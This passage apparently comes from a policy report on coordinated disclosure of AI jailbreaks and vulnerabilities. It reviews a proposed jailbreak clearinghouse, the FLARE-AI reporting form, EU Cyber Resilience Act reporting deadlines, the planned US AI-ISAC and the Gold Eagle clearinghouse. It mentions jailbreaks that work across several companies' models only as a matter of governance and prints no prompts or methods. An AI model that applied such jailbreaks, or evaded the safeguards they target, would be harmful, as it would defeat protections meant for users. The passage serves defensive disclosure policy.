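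Barton-Cooper and Gleave reasonably propose a clearinghouse that would publish how often people jailbreak each model, how serious the jailbreaks are and how long the fixes take, without revealing any prompts. It would also use the participating companies' money to pay people who find jailbreaks, so it would depend on the companies whose records it published. Long-term funding that a company could not withdraw after a bad result would reduce this dependence.

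Easy reporting could also overwhelm the recipients. Researchers who tried FLARE-AI warned that people might submit many versions of the same prompt, and they suggested software that recognises reports with similar meanings. The extra volume matters most for CERT/CC, whose experts review reports by hand, and for small developers, who may not be able to process the new format automatically. These are good reasons to keep each list of recipients short and have a person check it, but not strong arguments against a common form.

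### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Reporting to FLARE-AI and CERT/CC is voluntary. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes some reporting compulsory for manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU. Its reporting rules apply from 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties from 11 December 2027.

The reporting rules cover severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it. The manufacturer must meet three deadlines for an exploited vulnerability.

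| Deadline | What the manufacturer sends |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the exploitation | An early warning |
| 72 hours after learning of it | A fuller notification |
| 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available | A final report |

The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the vulnerability and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. These rules would have applied only where there was evidence of an attack, and researchers found most of the flaws that rival AI products have shared. With such evidence, the duty to tell users would have been useful where vendors fixed their coding agents without an advisory.

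The Act also requires a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product to tell whoever makes or maintains the component, and to share any fix it has written. This duty begins in December 2027. It could help with shared code such as SGLang, an inference server that several large competitors use. A company that fixed a flaw in its own product's copy would have to share the fix with the maintainers, who could then protect other users, including the company's rivals.

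Neither duty requires a company to warn a competitor that has built the same flaw into its own product. Under the component rule, a company informs the maintainer of shared code, but a horizontal flaw has no such maintainer.

The Act also covers only some hosted AI. It applies to products and to the remote processing they need to work, if the manufacturer designed that processing or is responsible for it. It covers a code editor that runs on the user's computer and probably the editor company's own server, but probably not a chatbot that people use only through a website. Coverage is less clear when one company's editor relies on another company's hosted model, as is common among AI coding tools.

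Jailbreaks will probably fall outside the reporting rules in most cases because they may not compromise any system. The same problem arises under the US information-sharing law of 2015. The EU's AI Act has separate rules on reporting serious incidents for high-risk AI systems, but they cover harm that has occurred, not weaknesses that a rival could still fix. Longpre and colleagues note that FLARE-AI does not prepare reports for regulators under either law.

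### The US clearinghouse and information-sharing centre

The US government has relied on voluntary measures. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), modelled on the centres that banks, hospitals and water companies use to exchange warnings. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the task to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House cyber office.

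IT-ISAC, the existing centre for technology companies, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the current centres could do the work. It has an obvious interest in that answer, but officials also worried about duplication. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA said the proposal was still a "pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The proposed centre does not appear to have opened since.

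Another lapse in the 2015 information-sharing law would also affect a new centre. CNAS (2026) found that the administration's approach relied heavily on the voluntary cooperation this law makes possible.

The government set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse more quickly. An executive order of 2 June 2026 required the Treasury to form it with other agencies, in "voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and infrastructure operators (quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2026). The order allowed 30 days for this, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, and the White House (2026) announced that it was already receiving reports and deciding which flaws were most urgent.

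Gold Eagle covers vulnerabilities that people find with AI, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. These are mostly flaws in ordinary software, so the name "AI clearinghouse" is slightly misleading. A bug in an open-source inference server would be covered, because the server is software that many companies run, but a jailbreak that works on Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini probably would not.

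The White House announcement did not explain, even for software flaws, how companies would join the clearinghouse or how it would protect sensitive reports, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). Someone who found a flaw that several vendors had not yet fixed would want to know both before reporting it there.

On 4 October, President Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible role in it. A month later, experts said in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. CISA takes part in Gold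 Eagle and belongs to the department that was to lead the AI-ISAC, so its absence could also make the three efforts harder to connect.

The task force met on 12 November to discuss standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Those reports would come from the victims of attacks, so an AI company would not learn from them about a weakness that a researcher had found in another company's model.

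Congress may eventually give the government a central role in tracking AI misbehaviour. An article on traeai reports that a bill announced in June would do this, and that members of the FLARE-AI group advised on it. For now, someone in the United States who finds a flaw in several companies' models can ask CERT/CC to coordinate the response, but none of these federal measures requires the companies to cooperate.
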